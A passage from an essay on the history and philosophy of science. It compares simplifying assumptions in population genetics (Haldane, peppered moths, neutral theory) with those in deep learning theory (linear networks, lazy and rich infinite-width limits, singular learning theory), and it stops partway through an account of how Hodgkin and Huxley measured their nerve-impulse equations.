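These results support the direction of Haldane's estimate better than its size. Kettlewell measured survival over a few days, whereas s covers everything that affects the number of offspring. Haldane understood the difference. Cook and Turner report that he wrote to Kettlewell in 1956 asking how many extra pale moths died each day and what share of their eggs they laid on each day of life.

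Critics objected that Kettlewell had released too many moths close together and put them on tree trunks, where they might not normally rest. Michael Majerus designed a much larger experiment to meet these objections, and after his death Cook, Grant and colleagues (2012) published the results in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*. Over six years, Majerus released 4,864 moths at low density in a garden near Cambridge. Each moth settled overnight inside a netting sleeve around a branch, and he removed the sleeve before dawn. He counted a moth as eaten if it was missing four hours after sunrise, and saw birds take about a quarter of those that disappeared. While climbing the trees, he also recorded where 135 wild moths were resting, and found 35% of them on trunks and most of the others on branches.

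In this unpolluted garden, the black moths' daily survival was 91% of the pale moths' (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). The decline of the black form in the area suggests an s of 0.1 to 0.2 per generation against it, and the difference in daily survival is enough to explain this because a moth lives for several days. Two days after the paper appeared, Jerry Coyne, a biologist whose critical review in 1998 had helped to spread the doubts, published *The peppered moth story is solid* (2012) on the blog Why Evolution Is True.

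Before 2018, people had judged the moths' camouflage by eye, although birds, unlike people, see ultraviolet light. In *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value of peppered moth camouflage*, Walton and Stevens (2018) used a model of bird vision to confirm that pale moths match lichen better than black ones do. They also pinned 500 paper moths with pastry bodies to lichen-covered trees. After 48 hours, an estimated 64% of the pale moths and 43% of the black ones had survived.

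Selection is rarely this strong. *Estimation of Selection Intensity Against Dark Color Forms of the Spittlebug* cites an average selection intensity of 0.113 for the decline of the black moth at 26 British sites and finds a disadvantage of only one to two per cent for dark spittlebugs.

### Correcting the simplifications

In *A Defense of Beanbag Genetics*, Haldane listed the assumptions he had made in his first paper forty years earlier: an infinite population, separate generations, random mating, two alleles with one completely recessive, perfect Mendelian inheritance without mutation, and constant selection that acts equally on both sexes. Some of these were easy to relax. Wright had found a way to measure inbreeding, and incomplete dominance complicated the mathematics only slightly. Selection that is variable from year to year and from place to place, "as it always is", was much harder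 to handle, and Haldane admitted that nobody had solved such problems.

Biologists used data on the peppered moth to choose between two corrections. The black form never quite eliminated the pale one around Manchester. Haldane suggested in 1956 that moths with one copy of each allele might be fitter than either pure type, which would keep both alleles in the population. The other explanation was that pale moths might have been arriving from elsewhere, which would violate the usual assumption of no migration. Biologists at the time thought the moths moved too little for that.

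Clean-air laws later reversed the trend and made a test possible. On the Wirral, near Liverpool, black moths fell from 94.2% of the population in 1959 to 2.7% in 2002. The Hardy–Weinberg proportions imply that about 40% of the black moths carried a hidden pale allele in 1959, and 98% in 2002. If these mixed moths had been fitter, the pale moths' advantage over black ones should have shrunk. Cook and Turner report that it tended to grow, although cleaner air may be part of the reason. Biologists also discovered that the wind carries newly hatched caterpillars on silk threads, so migration is much greater than they had believed. Geneticists could add migration to Haldane's equation as one more term. Rashevsky's droplet model had a deeper problem, because it lacked the machinery that divides a cell, and no measurement of its constants could have supplied that.

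### The beanbag dispute

Treating genes as independent units was a harder simplification to correct. In 1959 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr complained that the mathematical school described evolution as if it were adding beans to a bag and taking others out. Genes interact, so the effect of one depends on which others the animal carries. Mayr accepted that this "beanbag genetics" had restored the prestige of natural selection, but asked what exactly the mathematics had contributed to evolutionary theory.

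Haldane agreed that beanbag genetics does not explain how genes act in the body, but argued that it can work without such an explanation. Suppose one type of plant produces 10% more seeds than another, and its seeds germinate 95% as well. Its net advantage is about 4.5%. A geneticist who also knows how the plants mate and spread can work out what will happen without knowing why they differ.

Haldane also argued that algebra reveals mistakes that words conceal. One such mistake is to infer that mutation must set the pace of evolution because it is the slowest process. In a species with several hundred thousand members, almost every mutation occurs several times in each generation, so Haldane concluded that mutation need not set the pace. The population geneticist Warren Ewens doubted this in *On Haldane's 'defense of beanbag genetics'* (2008), because few mutations are beneficial and chance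 eliminates most of those. Even Wright had thought that the mutation rate could limit evolution.

A better example for the defence is Haldane's work on the Rh blood groups. Rh-positive babies of Rh-negative mothers sometimes died. Each such death removes one positive and one negative allele, which is a proportionally greater loss for the rarer allele, so the two cannot remain in a stable balance. Haldane inferred that modern Europeans descend from a mixture of peoples, some with mostly positive alleles and others with mostly negative ones. Nobody then knew of a people with mostly negative alleles, but he reported that researchers had found two by 1964, one in northern Spain and one in a Swiss canton.

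Ewens thought that Haldane's defence dwelt too much on small points, and would have started with Fisher's argument that Darwin's theory needs Mendelian inheritance to work. But he conceded that, even in 2008, population geneticists had not come close to answering Mayr with models of many genes. This limits the theory's domain of validity. One-gene models work well for a trait like the moth's colour, which depends mainly on one gene with a large effect, but they are much less reliable for traits that depend on many interacting genes.

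### A theory short of data

In *The Genetic Basis of Evolutionary Change* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that population genetics had for decades been a rich and powerful theory with almost no suitable facts to work on. Haldane had admitted this ten years earlier and explained why. If a cross should produce two types of offspring in equal numbers, but one type makes up 51%, the difference could drive evolution that is very rapid on a geological timescale. But a researcher would have to examine 10,000 animals to distinguish that difference from chance at the usual standard, and 25,000 to be reasonably certain.

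The shortage of data prolonged a dispute between Fisher and Wright. According to James Crow's foreword to Haldane's *Selected Genetic Papers* (1990), Fisher analysed selection in a large, well-mixed population, while Wright emphasised divided populations in which chance helps to bring about favourable combinations of genes. Allele frequencies change by chance, or drift, even without selection, because each generation inherits only a sample of its parents' alleles. With N breeding individuals, the typical drift in one generation is √(pq/2N), where q is the allele's frequency and p is 1 − q. If N is 500 and q is 0.1, this is about one percentage point.

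In 1947 Fisher and his colleague E. B. Ford argued that the frequency of an unusual form in a colony of scarlet tiger moths near Oxford was fluctuating too much for drift to explain, but Wright disagreed. Naturalists went on to collect 52 years of counts from the colony, which *Selection Estimation from Genetic Time-Series Data* reanalyses. Some of the samples were very small. The smallest, of 24 moths, contains only 48 copies of the gene, so for an allele at 10% the sampling error alone is more than four percentage points, which would hide the drift.

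Fisher and Wright largely shared their equations and disagreed about quantities such as population size and migration, so better data could in principle settle their dispute. This put them in a better position than Rashevsky and Hill, whose theories of nerve excitation predicted the same firing times as each other in every experiment.

### Kimura's neutral theory

In the 1960s biologists began to measure variation in proteins directly, and found much more of it than many had expected. Motoo Kimura proposed in 1968 that most of this variation makes no difference to fitness and spreads by chance alone. He relied partly on Haldane's 1957 calculation that each replacement of one allele by another through selection requires many deaths. Proteins seemed to be changing too fast for any species to survive the number of deaths that selection would have required.

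The theory's best-known result takes only a few lines. A population of N individuals has 2N copies of each gene. If neutral mutations arise at a rate μ per copy in each generation, 2Nμ new ones appear. Since no copy has an advantage, each has a chance of 1/(2N) of eventually replacing all the others. The rate of replacement is therefore

2Nμ × 1/(2N) = μ

Population size cancels out, and neutral evolution proceeds at exactly the mutation rate.

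Ewens rejects the cost-of-selection calculation that led Kimura to the neutral theory. The calculation multiplies fitnesses across genes as if each gene acted separately, which yields absurdly high totals. Mayr's objection was correct on this point. The calculation also implies that a species cannot support a reproductive excess above about 10% in its fittest type, but Haldane's peppered moths had several times that.

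The neutral theory has survived the loss of this argument because it makes definite predictions about patterns in DNA. These predictions proved difficult to test, and results from the 1970s onwards were often inconclusive. Individuals in a population share ancestors, so each extra one adds little new information. Statistical error usually falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, n, but here it often falls in inverse proportion to the square root of log n. Increasing a sample from 100 to 10,000 would normally reduce the error by 90%, but in this case by only about 29%.

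Later tests examine longer stretches of DNA. When an allele spreads quickly under selection, it carries neighbouring DNA with it and leaves a region with unusually little variation. This is called a selective sweep. Cook and colleagues cite evidence that one occurred around the peppered moth's colour gene, starting from a single mutation. Geneticists now commonly use the neutral theory as a baseline when looking for selection, though they still disagree about how much of evolution it explains.

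### How far population genetics was theory-first

The founders took their account of inheritance from experiments, but they developed their theory of selection long before most of the measurements that could test it. Haldane published his estimate of selection on the peppered moth 29 years before Kettlewell released moths to test the explanation for it, and molecular data came about four decades after the theory. A funder who always required data first would have rejected one of the most successful theories in biology.

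The long wait did less harm than it might have because the equations contained quantities that naturalists knew how to look for, such as allele frequencies, survival and migration. Haldane thought that an important function of the theory was "to show what kind of numerical data are needed". He also had more respect for experiment than Rashevsky did. In 1911 he noticed signs in another scientist's mouse data that two genes tended to be inherited together, which nobody had yet shown in a vertebrate. The geneticist Reginald Punnett advised him to get his own experimental evidence, and he did not publish until 1915, according to the introduction to *Selected Genetic Papers*.

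Members of a research programme should be able to name, for each important simplification, a measurement that would show it to be wrong and the part of the equations that would then change. Population geneticists could do this for most of their assumptions long before anyone made the measurements. A programme is failing if its members keep adding simplifications to make the mathematics easier and none of them can describe an observation that would lead them to withdraw one.

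## What theories of deep learning simplify away

Almost thirty years passed before anyone tested Haldane's estimate for the peppered moth in the field. Deep learning theorists can often test a simplification much sooner, by training one network with it and another without it. If the two networks differ, the next question is whether the theory can accommodate what the simplification left out.

### Learning mechanics

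Simon and colleagues want a theory that describes how training proceeds, what representations form inside a network, what the final weights look like, and how well the network performs. It would mostly predict overall statistics, much as the physics of gases predicts pressure without tracking each molecule.

They offer five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. Other networks become simpler in the limit of infinite size. Simple empirical laws describe some overall quantities, such as the loss. Theorists have learned to separate the effects of some hyperparameters from the rest of training. Networks that differ in design and data often turn out alike. Most of the simplifications are in the first two kinds of evidence, the solvable networks and the infinite limits.

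The proposal also sets seven aims for learning mechanics: it should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. "Fundamental" means that theorists may make assumptions about weights and dynamics for now, but must eventually derive them from the basic description of training. Rashevsky similarly promised that the complications would come later, so it matters how far deep learning theorists have kept their own promise.

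### Networks without the nonlinearity

A deep linear network leaves out the nonlinear step between layers. It can compute only what a single linear layer could, because multiplying by two matrices in turn is the same as multiplying by their product. Training is still complicated, because gradient descent adjusts each matrix separately while the loss depends on their product.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this case by splitting the task into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs. In data about living things, for example, a strong mode might separate animals from plants and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. The strength s of a mode can be calculated from the data before training starts. If u is the amount of the mode that the network has learned so far, then with two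 layers of weights and a suitable unit of time,

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Learning is slow while u is small, speeds up as u grows, and stops when u reaches s. The time needed to get from a starting value u₀ to u is

t = (1/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

Suppose two modes have strengths 4 and 1, and both start at 0.001. The stronger mode is half learned at t = 1.04, when the weaker one has reached less than 1% of its final size. The weaker mode is half learned only at t = 3.45. The stronger mode grows from 10% to 90% of its final size between t = 0.76 and t = 1.31, and the weaker mode doesn't reach 10% until t = 2.35. The loss therefore drops steeply, stays almost level, and then drops again.

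The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, a very small learning rate, and starting weights that keep the modes from interfering with each other. Simulations that started from small random weights still came close to the formula. A network with a nonlinear step also came close on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues warned that this agreement was "likely to be problem dependent".

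The model leaves out the noise that arises because engineers usually estimate the gradient from a few examples at a time. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) have since added this noise in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* and found that it did not fundamentally alter the stages of training.

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) restores a smooth nonlinearity and calculates the length of the first plateau. The length depends on how many layers start with small weights and how small those weights are. Reducing the scale of those weights from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the plateau about twice as long if two layers start small, about ten times as long if three do, and about a hundred times as long if four do. Deep linear networks in which every layer starts with small weights follow the same law.

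This is real progress, but it restores the nonlinearity where it matters least, during the first plateau, when signals in the network are so weak that the nonlinear step is nearly linear. Rawal and DeWeese also found that in a network with a single output, several features emerge together instead of in stages. This is consistent with the linear theory, in which a single output allows only one mode, but it doesn't support staged learning in nonlinear networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes staged learning throughout the training of deeper networks as an open problem.

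### Infinitely wide networks with frozen features

Another simplification keeps the nonlinear step but treats the output as a straight-line function of the parameters. If θ₀ stands for their starting values, then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where ∇f lists how much the output changes when each parameter changes slightly. Training then depends on the neural tangent kernel, which compares these lists for two inputs:

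K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The kernel measures how much a training step on one input also changes the output for another. Suppose K is 1 for a photograph paired with itself and 0.8 for that photograph paired with a second one. A step that raises the output for the first by 0.1 then raises the output for the second by 0.08. During training on examples xᵢ with correct answers yᵢ, the output for any input x changes at the rate

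df(x)/dt = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

If K stays fixed, these equations are linear and theorists can solve them exactly. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that K stays fixed in the limit of infinite width.

Suppose a network's output is the sum of n neurons' contributions divided by √n, which is roughly the usual scaling. If training shifts every contribution by δ in a helpful direction, the output changes by nδ/√n, or √n × δ. To change the output by 1, each contribution has to shift by only 0.01 with 10,000 neurons, and by only 0.001 with a million. In an infinitely wide network, the neurons hardly change, so the network never learns new features, meaning internal representations adapted to the data.

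Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called this behaviour lazy training and showed that scaling up a model's output can produce it at any width. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A standard wide network of the VGG-11 design classified 89.7% of new images correctly, while its lazy version classified 61.7% correctly. For a ResNet, another common design, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. Frozen features may not explain the whole gap, because the lazy networks also failed to fit their training images. Another group had reached 77.4% with a specially designed lazy network.

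The lazy limit fails most clearly for networks that learn a representation from one task and reuse it for another, as language models do. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) trained networks to represent each word as a list of numbers. The lists for American cities and states were essentially random in the lazy limit, but with feature learning they separated into one group for cities and another for states. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives the kernel and then objects that "this cannot be the crux of deep learning", because nothing that happens inside the network affects a frozen kernel.

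The lazy limit is still useful. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, which trains an existing language model a little further, is close to lazy. The limit also allows rigorous proofs. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a sufficiently wide two-layer network fits its training data at an exponential rate. But for 16 training examples, the theorem requires at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ neurons, far more than the number of parameters in the largest models. Narrower networks may behave the same way, but the theorem does not cover them.

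### Infinitely wide networks that learn features

Theorists restored feature learning by changing the scaling, which produces the rich limit. If the network divides the sum of its n neurons' contributions by n instead of √n, a shift of δ in each contribution changes the output by nδ/n = δ. A given change in the output therefore requires each neuron to move by the same amount, however wide the network is.

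Yang and Hu extended the idea to deep networks and proved that, within a broad family of scalings, every stable limit in which the network learns anything is either lazy or rich. No scaling in the family leads to a halfway case. In their word experiments, the infinitely wide rich network did better than the finite ones, which approached its performance as they became wider. (The same scaling lets engineers tune hyperparameters on a small model and reuse them on a large one.)

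The rich limit describes the neurons as a population and leaves out what any one of them does. That may be enough to predict the loss, but it may be less adequate for predicting a behaviour that depends on a handful of neurons.

Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis, by analogy with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into cells. Finer cells take more computing time but bring the model closer to the continuous equations. If the hypothesis is right, finite size generally makes a network worse, and its only advantage is that it requires less computation. Evidence that finite size brings a general benefit "that cannot be achieved any other way" would refute the hypothesis.

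That condition is hard to meet, because a defender can always suggest that some other method might give the same benefit. Simon and colleagues concede that nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely. Narrower versions are easier to test. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) compared networks of different widths on vision and language tasks. Wide enough networks agreed closely in what they learned and in their internal representations, but differences grew late in training and when the data repeated many times.

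The hypothesis also has to specify which infinite network a finite one approximates, and depth is one complication. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) explains that the infinite-width description of an ordinary network breaks down when depth grows in proportion to width. In a recurrent network, which applies the same weights repeatedly, it breaks down after a number of steps proportional to the square root of the width. If the constants are similar, at a width of 10,000 the description would break down after hundreds of steps in a recurrent network, compared with many thousands of layers in an ordinary one.

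Theories of deep learning also simplify away the amount of data. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the ratio of training examples to width may matter more than whether a network is in the lazy or rich regime. *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (2026) objects to treating finite width as mere error, because finite width creates interactions that the infinite limit lacks. Those interactions would refute the hypothesis only if they also improved performance.

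### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory simplifies the training process itself. It replaces gradient descent with Bayesian learning, which considers all parameter settings at once and gives more weight to those that fit the data better. Each region of parameter space has a free energy F, and regions with lower free energy receive more weight. Watanabe showed that for a large number n of training examples,

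F ≈ nL + λ ln n

Here L is the lowest loss per example in the region. The learning coefficient λ describes how quickly the set of nearly optimal settings shrinks as the allowed excess loss, ε, decreases. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of L is roughly proportional to ε^λ.

If a model has two parameters, a and b, and its loss is a² + b², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If b has no effect and the loss is a², they form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is ½. In general, λ is half the number of parameters when the loss curves upwards in every direction from its lowest point. Neural networks usually have many directions in which the loss stays flat, so their λ is smaller.

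The formula describes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50, and another has a loss of 0.12 and a λ of 10. With 10,000 examples, the simpler solution has the lower free energy, by about 168. The more accurate solution has the lower free energy from just under 20,000 examples onward, and with 100,000 the difference is about 1,540. Supporters hope to understand training as a series of such transitions.

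In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob objects that real networks may never reach the conditions under which the formula holds. The mathematics fixes the number of parameters and lets the number of examples grow without limit. Real networks have so many parameters that, in the worst case, the formula would need exponentially many examples to be accurate.

The flat directions also have to be exactly flat. If the loss in the example above were a² + 0.000001b², λ would appear to be ½ until n reached about a million and would then rise to 1. A network could have thousands of nearly flat directions, each with a slightly different curvature, and λ might not settle at one value over any realistic range of n.

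Vaintrob gives two examples. The first is networks that learn clock arithmetic, where another theory correctly predicted the free energy by treating each neuron as a random draw from a distribution, without referring to any flat region. The second is approximating a network's weight matrix by the product of two smaller ones. The components of measured matrices range gradually from large to small, but the singular theory requires a clear gap between those that matter and those that are zero. Vaintrob reports that the theory then gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong, but only sketches the calculation.

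Defenders have several possible replies, some of which Vaintrob anticipates. Worst-case estimates are often far too pessimistic. The important structure might lie in the components that don't fade gradually, and splitting a matrix in two may be a poor model of learning in general. Vaintrob also values much of the experimental work done under the theory's name. In one study, estimates of λ tracked the length of description needed for the algorithm a network had learned. Such estimates can be useful even where the formula fails.

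The dispute is at least partly testable. If the formula applies to a network, estimates of λ should level off as the number of examples increases. Vaintrob believes they do not in the cases of most interest.

### Renormalisation and effective theories

Most of the simplifications above start with a decision about what to ignore. Physicists use renormalisation to make such decisions systematically. They average over fine details, adjust the remaining quantities to compensate, and repeat.

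For example, in a long row of small magnets that point up or down, a coupling J makes neighbours tend to align. A physicist can sum over both positions of every second magnet. The remaining magnets behave exactly like a row with a weaker coupling J′, given by tanh J′ = (tanh J)². A coupling of 1 becomes 0.66, and another round makes it 0.35. Each round removes half the magnets without changing any prediction about the rest. In most systems the procedure is only approximate and creates new interactions, but many of these shrink at each step, so the physicist can drop them and keep an effective theory that is valid at one scale.

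*Renormalization Redux* describes how physicists have applied the idea to neural networks. One approach starts from the infinite-width limit, in which neurons do not interact, and adds interactions as corrections in powers of depth divided by width. For a network with 20 layers and 1,000 neurons per layer, that ratio is 0.02 and its square is 0.0004, so a theorist might keep the first correction and drop the rest. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) gives rules for calculating these corrections to the neural tangent kernel.

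This justification is weaker for networks than for magnets. In a crystal, the spacing between atoms sets a natural smallest scale, and it is obvious which atoms are close together. Lauren, who wrote a roadmap for this research at the AI safety organisation PIBBSS, acknowledges that closeness in a network could depend on the data, the starting weights, the learning rate and the network's size. Without an agreed scale, theorists cannot be sure that the details they discard are unimportant.

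A commenter on *Renormalization Redux* asked whether the method could find a tiger's organs, or perhaps only its overall temperature, from chemical measurements of every part of its body in scrambled order. The reply cited semiconductors, where physicists model the nearest impurities one by one and treat distant ones as background noise. A similar approach might work for a network with a few specialised circuits, but that is only a hope so far. The reply also acknowledged that AI systems as a whole do not fit the nearly non-interacting theories, which can represent only correlations in the data.

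### The structure of natural data

The largest omission is the structure of real data. No learning method can do well on arbitrary data, so the success of neural networks must depend on something that photographs, speech and text have in common. Yet Simon and colleagues acknowledge that much of deep learning theory has relied on highly simplified data.

Some theories include quantities that can be measured in any dataset, such as the mode strengths in Saxe and colleagues' equation and the signal that sets the length of Rawal and DeWeese's plateau. But both quantities capture only correlations between inputs and outputs. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct output is their product. Neither input is correlated with the output, because the output is positive half the time for each value of either input. The linear theory therefore contains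 no mode to learn, and Rawal and DeWeese's formula doesn't apply, even though a small nonlinear network can represent the rule.

Success on easy datasets can hide this gap. *Renormalization Redux* calls it an accident that a model limited to correlations can learn MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A theory that works on those digits may fail on photographs or text.

Researchers know some regularities of natural data. Images and sounds have similar patterns at many scales, word frequencies follow a power law, and images and text are both made of parts that contain smaller parts. Simon and colleagues suspect that a small set of statistics of the data may explain much of what a network learns, but finding that set is an open problem. They suggest that a theory might model the data with free parameters that researchers would fit to each dataset.

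### Spherical cells and random mating

Geneticists used measurements to correct for Haldane's assumption of random mating, but measurements could not have fixed Rashevsky's assumption of a spherical cell. Deep learning theory contains simplifications of both kinds.

| Simplification | What theorists can put back | Closer biological case |
|---|---|---|
| No nonlinear step | Noise, and a smooth nonlinearity during the first plateau | Random mating for early timing, the spherical cell for what the network can compute |
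| Lazy limit | Small changes in the kernel at finite width | Spherical cell |
| Rich limit | Effects of finite width, in part | Random mating |
| Exactly flat directions | Unsettled | Undecided until estimates of λ are compared with the formula at many values of n |
| Dropping weak interactions | Higher powers of depth divided by width | Random mating near the infinite-width limit, undecided elsewhere |
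| Simplified data | Correlations measured in real datasets | Random mating if a few more statistics suffice, otherwise the spherical cell |

The lazy limit is the closest match to Rashevsky's cell, since it removes the process that most needs explaining. But within about two years of the original theorem, other theorists had measured what the limit left out and built an alternative that included it. Rashevsky took much longer to collect data for his models, and then moved to a theory that was harder to test.

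The rich limit is even more like another of Haldane's assumptions, that the population is infinite. Many differences between networks shrink as width grows, just as chance effects shrink as a population grows. But geneticists have a formula for the size of those chance effects, while deep learning theorists are still working out the corresponding corrections for realistic networks.

Haldane's work also suggests that the missing theory of data need not be complete. He summarised the environment's effect on the gene with a single number, the selection coefficient, so he did not need to know how birds see moths. Deep learning theorists could do the same if they found a few measurable numbers that summarise a dataset's effect on training. Nobody yet knows which numbers would work for natural images and text, or whether a few would be enough.

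A funder can ask which measurements of a real dataset a theory uses, and what kind of data would make its predictions fail. It is a bad sign if the theorems cover more and more kinds of network but still assume that the data are random noise.

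## How Hodgkin and Huxley measured the terms of their equations

Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 equations for the nerve impulse have more than twenty free parameters, compared with one in Haldane's estimate for the peppered moth. They took the parameter values from experiments in which the nerve could not fire, then used the equations to calculate what happens when it fires.

### The impulse and the squid's giant axon

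An axon is the long fibre along which a nerve cell sends its signals. A thin membrane separates the fluid inside, which is rich in potassium, from the fluid outside, which is rich in sodium. Both are present as positively charged atoms, called ions. In an isolated squid axon at rest, the voltage inside is about 45 millivolts (mV) lower than outside. As an impulse passes, it rises to about 40 mV above the outside and falls back, all within a few milliseconds.

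Ions tend to move from where they are concentrated to where they are scarce, but the voltage across the membrane also pushes them. The voltage at which the two effects cancel is the ion's equilibrium potential. If sodium is ten times as concentrated outside the cell as inside, its equilibrium potential is about +58 mV. Sodium will therefore flow quickly into a resting cell if the membrane is permeable to it. Potassium has a negative equilibrium potential and tends to leak out.

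The German physiologist Julius Bernstein proposed in 1902 that a resting membrane lets only potassium through. In his theory, the membrane loses this selectivity during an impulse and the voltage falls to zero (Brown, 2022, *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers*). Hodgkin and Huxley tested the theory in 1939 by pushing an electrode down the inside of a squid's giant axon, which was possible because these axons are almost a thousand times thicker than human ones, according to the Nobel Prize's *Speed read*. They found that the voltage went far past zero during an impulse, contrary to Bernstein's prediction.

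In 1945 they published four possible explanations of this overshoot, "all of which were wrong", as Huxley (2002) recalled in *From Overshoot to Voltage Clamp*. The overshoot occurs because the membrane briefly becomes selectively permeable to sodium. Hodgkin and Bernard Katz confirmed this on squid axons in 1947 and published the work as *The effect of sodium ions on the electrical activity of the giant axon* (1949).

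### Two years of speculation

Hodgkin and Huxley still had to explain how sodium gets through a fatty membrane in which bare ions hardly dissolve. From 1946 to early 1948, alongside other experiments, they tried to do this by theory. They supposed that each sodium ion crosses attached to a carrier, a molecule that dissolves in fat. In this model, the resting voltage holds the carrier's negative end at the outer surface. When the inside becomes less negative, the carrier can turn round and release its sodium inside the cell.

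Huxley worked out the consequences on a hand-operated calculating machine. In his first three attempts, the voltage never returned to its resting value. In the fourth, the sodium current shut itself off and the potassium current started late, and the voltage returned to rest. Under the same assumptions, the calculated impulse travelled along the axon at 18.4 metres per second. It resembled real impulses in speed and most of its shape, but it overshot zero by only 11 mV.

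The carrier theory was nevertheless wrong. Huxley concluded that plausible results from a simulation are "not evidence that the theory is correct". He also admitted that records other researchers published in 1939 had clearly shown the delay in the potassium current. Several of the later calculations left this delay out.

### Holding the voltage still

To learn how the membrane behaves, an experimenter has to measure the current that crosses it at each voltage. This is difficult in a live axon because raising the internal voltage lets sodium in, and the sodium's positive charge raises the voltage further. The axon fires before anyone can measure the current at the voltage of interest.

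The voltage clamp uses feedback to hold the membrane at a voltage the experimenter chooses. One wire inside the axon senses the voltage, and an amplifier compares it with the chosen value. The amplifier then passes current through a second wire to remove any difference. If sodium ions carry 1 milliampere inward, the amplifier must carry 1 milliampere outward, so recording the amplifier's current also measures the ions' current. Because the wires run along the axon, they keep a whole stretch of membrane at the same voltage, which stops an impulse from travelling.

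The American biophysicist Kenneth Cole used such a device on squid axons in 1947. Hodgkin, Huxley and Katz began experiments with one in the summer of 1948. When they suddenly raised the voltage and held it there, current flowed inward for a moment and then outward for as long as the voltage stayed up.

Hodgkin and Huxley next replaced much of the sodium in the surrounding sea water with choline, an ion that does not carry current through the membrane as sodium does. The early current shrank or changed direction, but the late one remained. In *Currents carried by sodium and potassium ions through the membrane* (1952), they used the difference between the currents in the two solutions to separate the early sodium current from the late potassium current. They assumed that changing the solution did not affect the potassium current, and that it changed the size and direction of the sodium current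 but not its timing.

For example, suppose that the early current, before potassium contributes, is −1.0 in sea water and +0.2 in the choline solution, with inward currents negative. The sodium current in choline is then always −0.2 times its value in sea water. If the total currents a little later are +0.4 in sea water and +1.0 in choline, the sodium current in sea water must be −0.5 and the potassium current +0.9. Repeating this calculation at each moment gives a curve for each ion.

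The current an ion carries depends on its conductance, which is how easily it passes through the membrane, and on the driving force from the voltage and the ion's concentrations. The driving force is the difference between the actual voltage and the ion's equilibrium potential. Dividing the current by the driving force gives the conductance.

### The equations and their parameters

In their last paper of the series, Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, treated the membrane as an electrical circuit. The total current through each square centimetre is

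I = C dV/dt + gK n⁴(V − VK) + gNa m³h(V − VNa) + gL(V − VL)

The four terms are the current that charges the membrane, the potassium current, the sodium current, and a small leak of other ions.

| Symbol | Meaning | How they found it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Total current | Read from the clamp |
| V | Voltage, measured from its resting value | Set by the clamp, later calculated |
| C | Capacity of the membrane to store charge | From the brief surge of current when the voltage changes |
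| VK, VNa | Equilibrium potentials | From the voltages at which each current changes direction |
| gK, gNa | Largest possible conductances | Estimated from the conductances at large voltage steps |
| gL, VL | Conductance and equilibrium potential of the leak | Measured, though the conductance only roughly |
| n, m, h | Fractions between 0 and 1 that describe how far the membrane is open | Fitted to the conductance curves |

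The fraction n obeys

dn/dt = αₙ(1 − n) − βₙn

To interpret this equation, Hodgkin and Huxley tentatively proposed that potassium can cross the membrane at a given spot only when four similar particles are all in the right position. If n is the chance that one particle is in position, n⁴ is the chance that all four are. Particles move into position at the rate αₙ and out of it at the rate βₙ, and both rates depend on the voltage. The sodium fractions m and h obey equations of the same form. Sodium can enter as m rises, and the slower fall of h, called inactivation, then shuts off the sodium current even if the voltage stays high.

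Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power of n because potassium conductance rises after a delay but falls at once. The time constant is the time an exponential change takes to get about 63% of the way to its final value. In a quarter of that time, n rises from 0 to 0.22, but its fourth power reaches only 0.002. When n falls from 1, it reaches 0.78 after the same fraction of the time constant, and its fourth power has already dropped to 0.37.

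At a fixed voltage, n approaches the value αₙ/(αₙ + βₙ) with a time constant of 1/(αₙ + βₙ), so the clamp records determine both rates. In one axon, a step of 100 mV gave a final n of 0.953 and a time constant of 1.10 milliseconds. Dividing the final n by the time constant gives αₙ = 0.866 per millisecond, and dividing 1 − 0.953 by the time constant gives βₙ = 0.043 per millisecond. Hodgkin and Huxley repeated this at twelve voltages in that axon, added results from other axons, corrected for temperature, and drew smooth curves through the points.

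Hodgkin and Huxley chose the formulas for those curves mostly for convenience, since they saw little hope of calculating the conductances from first principles. With so many constants, they could have fitted almost any smooth set of voltage-clamp records, so the fit alone was not much of an achievement. The severe test was whether the same constants would also describe an axon whose voltage was no longer clamped, so that it could fire.

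### Predictions and observations

To calculate an impulse that occurs everywhere in a stretch of axon at once, Hodgkin and Huxley set the membrane current I to zero after a brief shock and calculated the voltage V step by step. A travelling impulse is harder to calculate because current also flows along the inside of the axon, and the impulse's speed is not known beforehand. Huxley therefore guessed a speed. The voltage went towards infinity in one direction if the guess was too high and in the other if it was too low, and it returned to rest only if the guess was correct.

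The speed θ follows from

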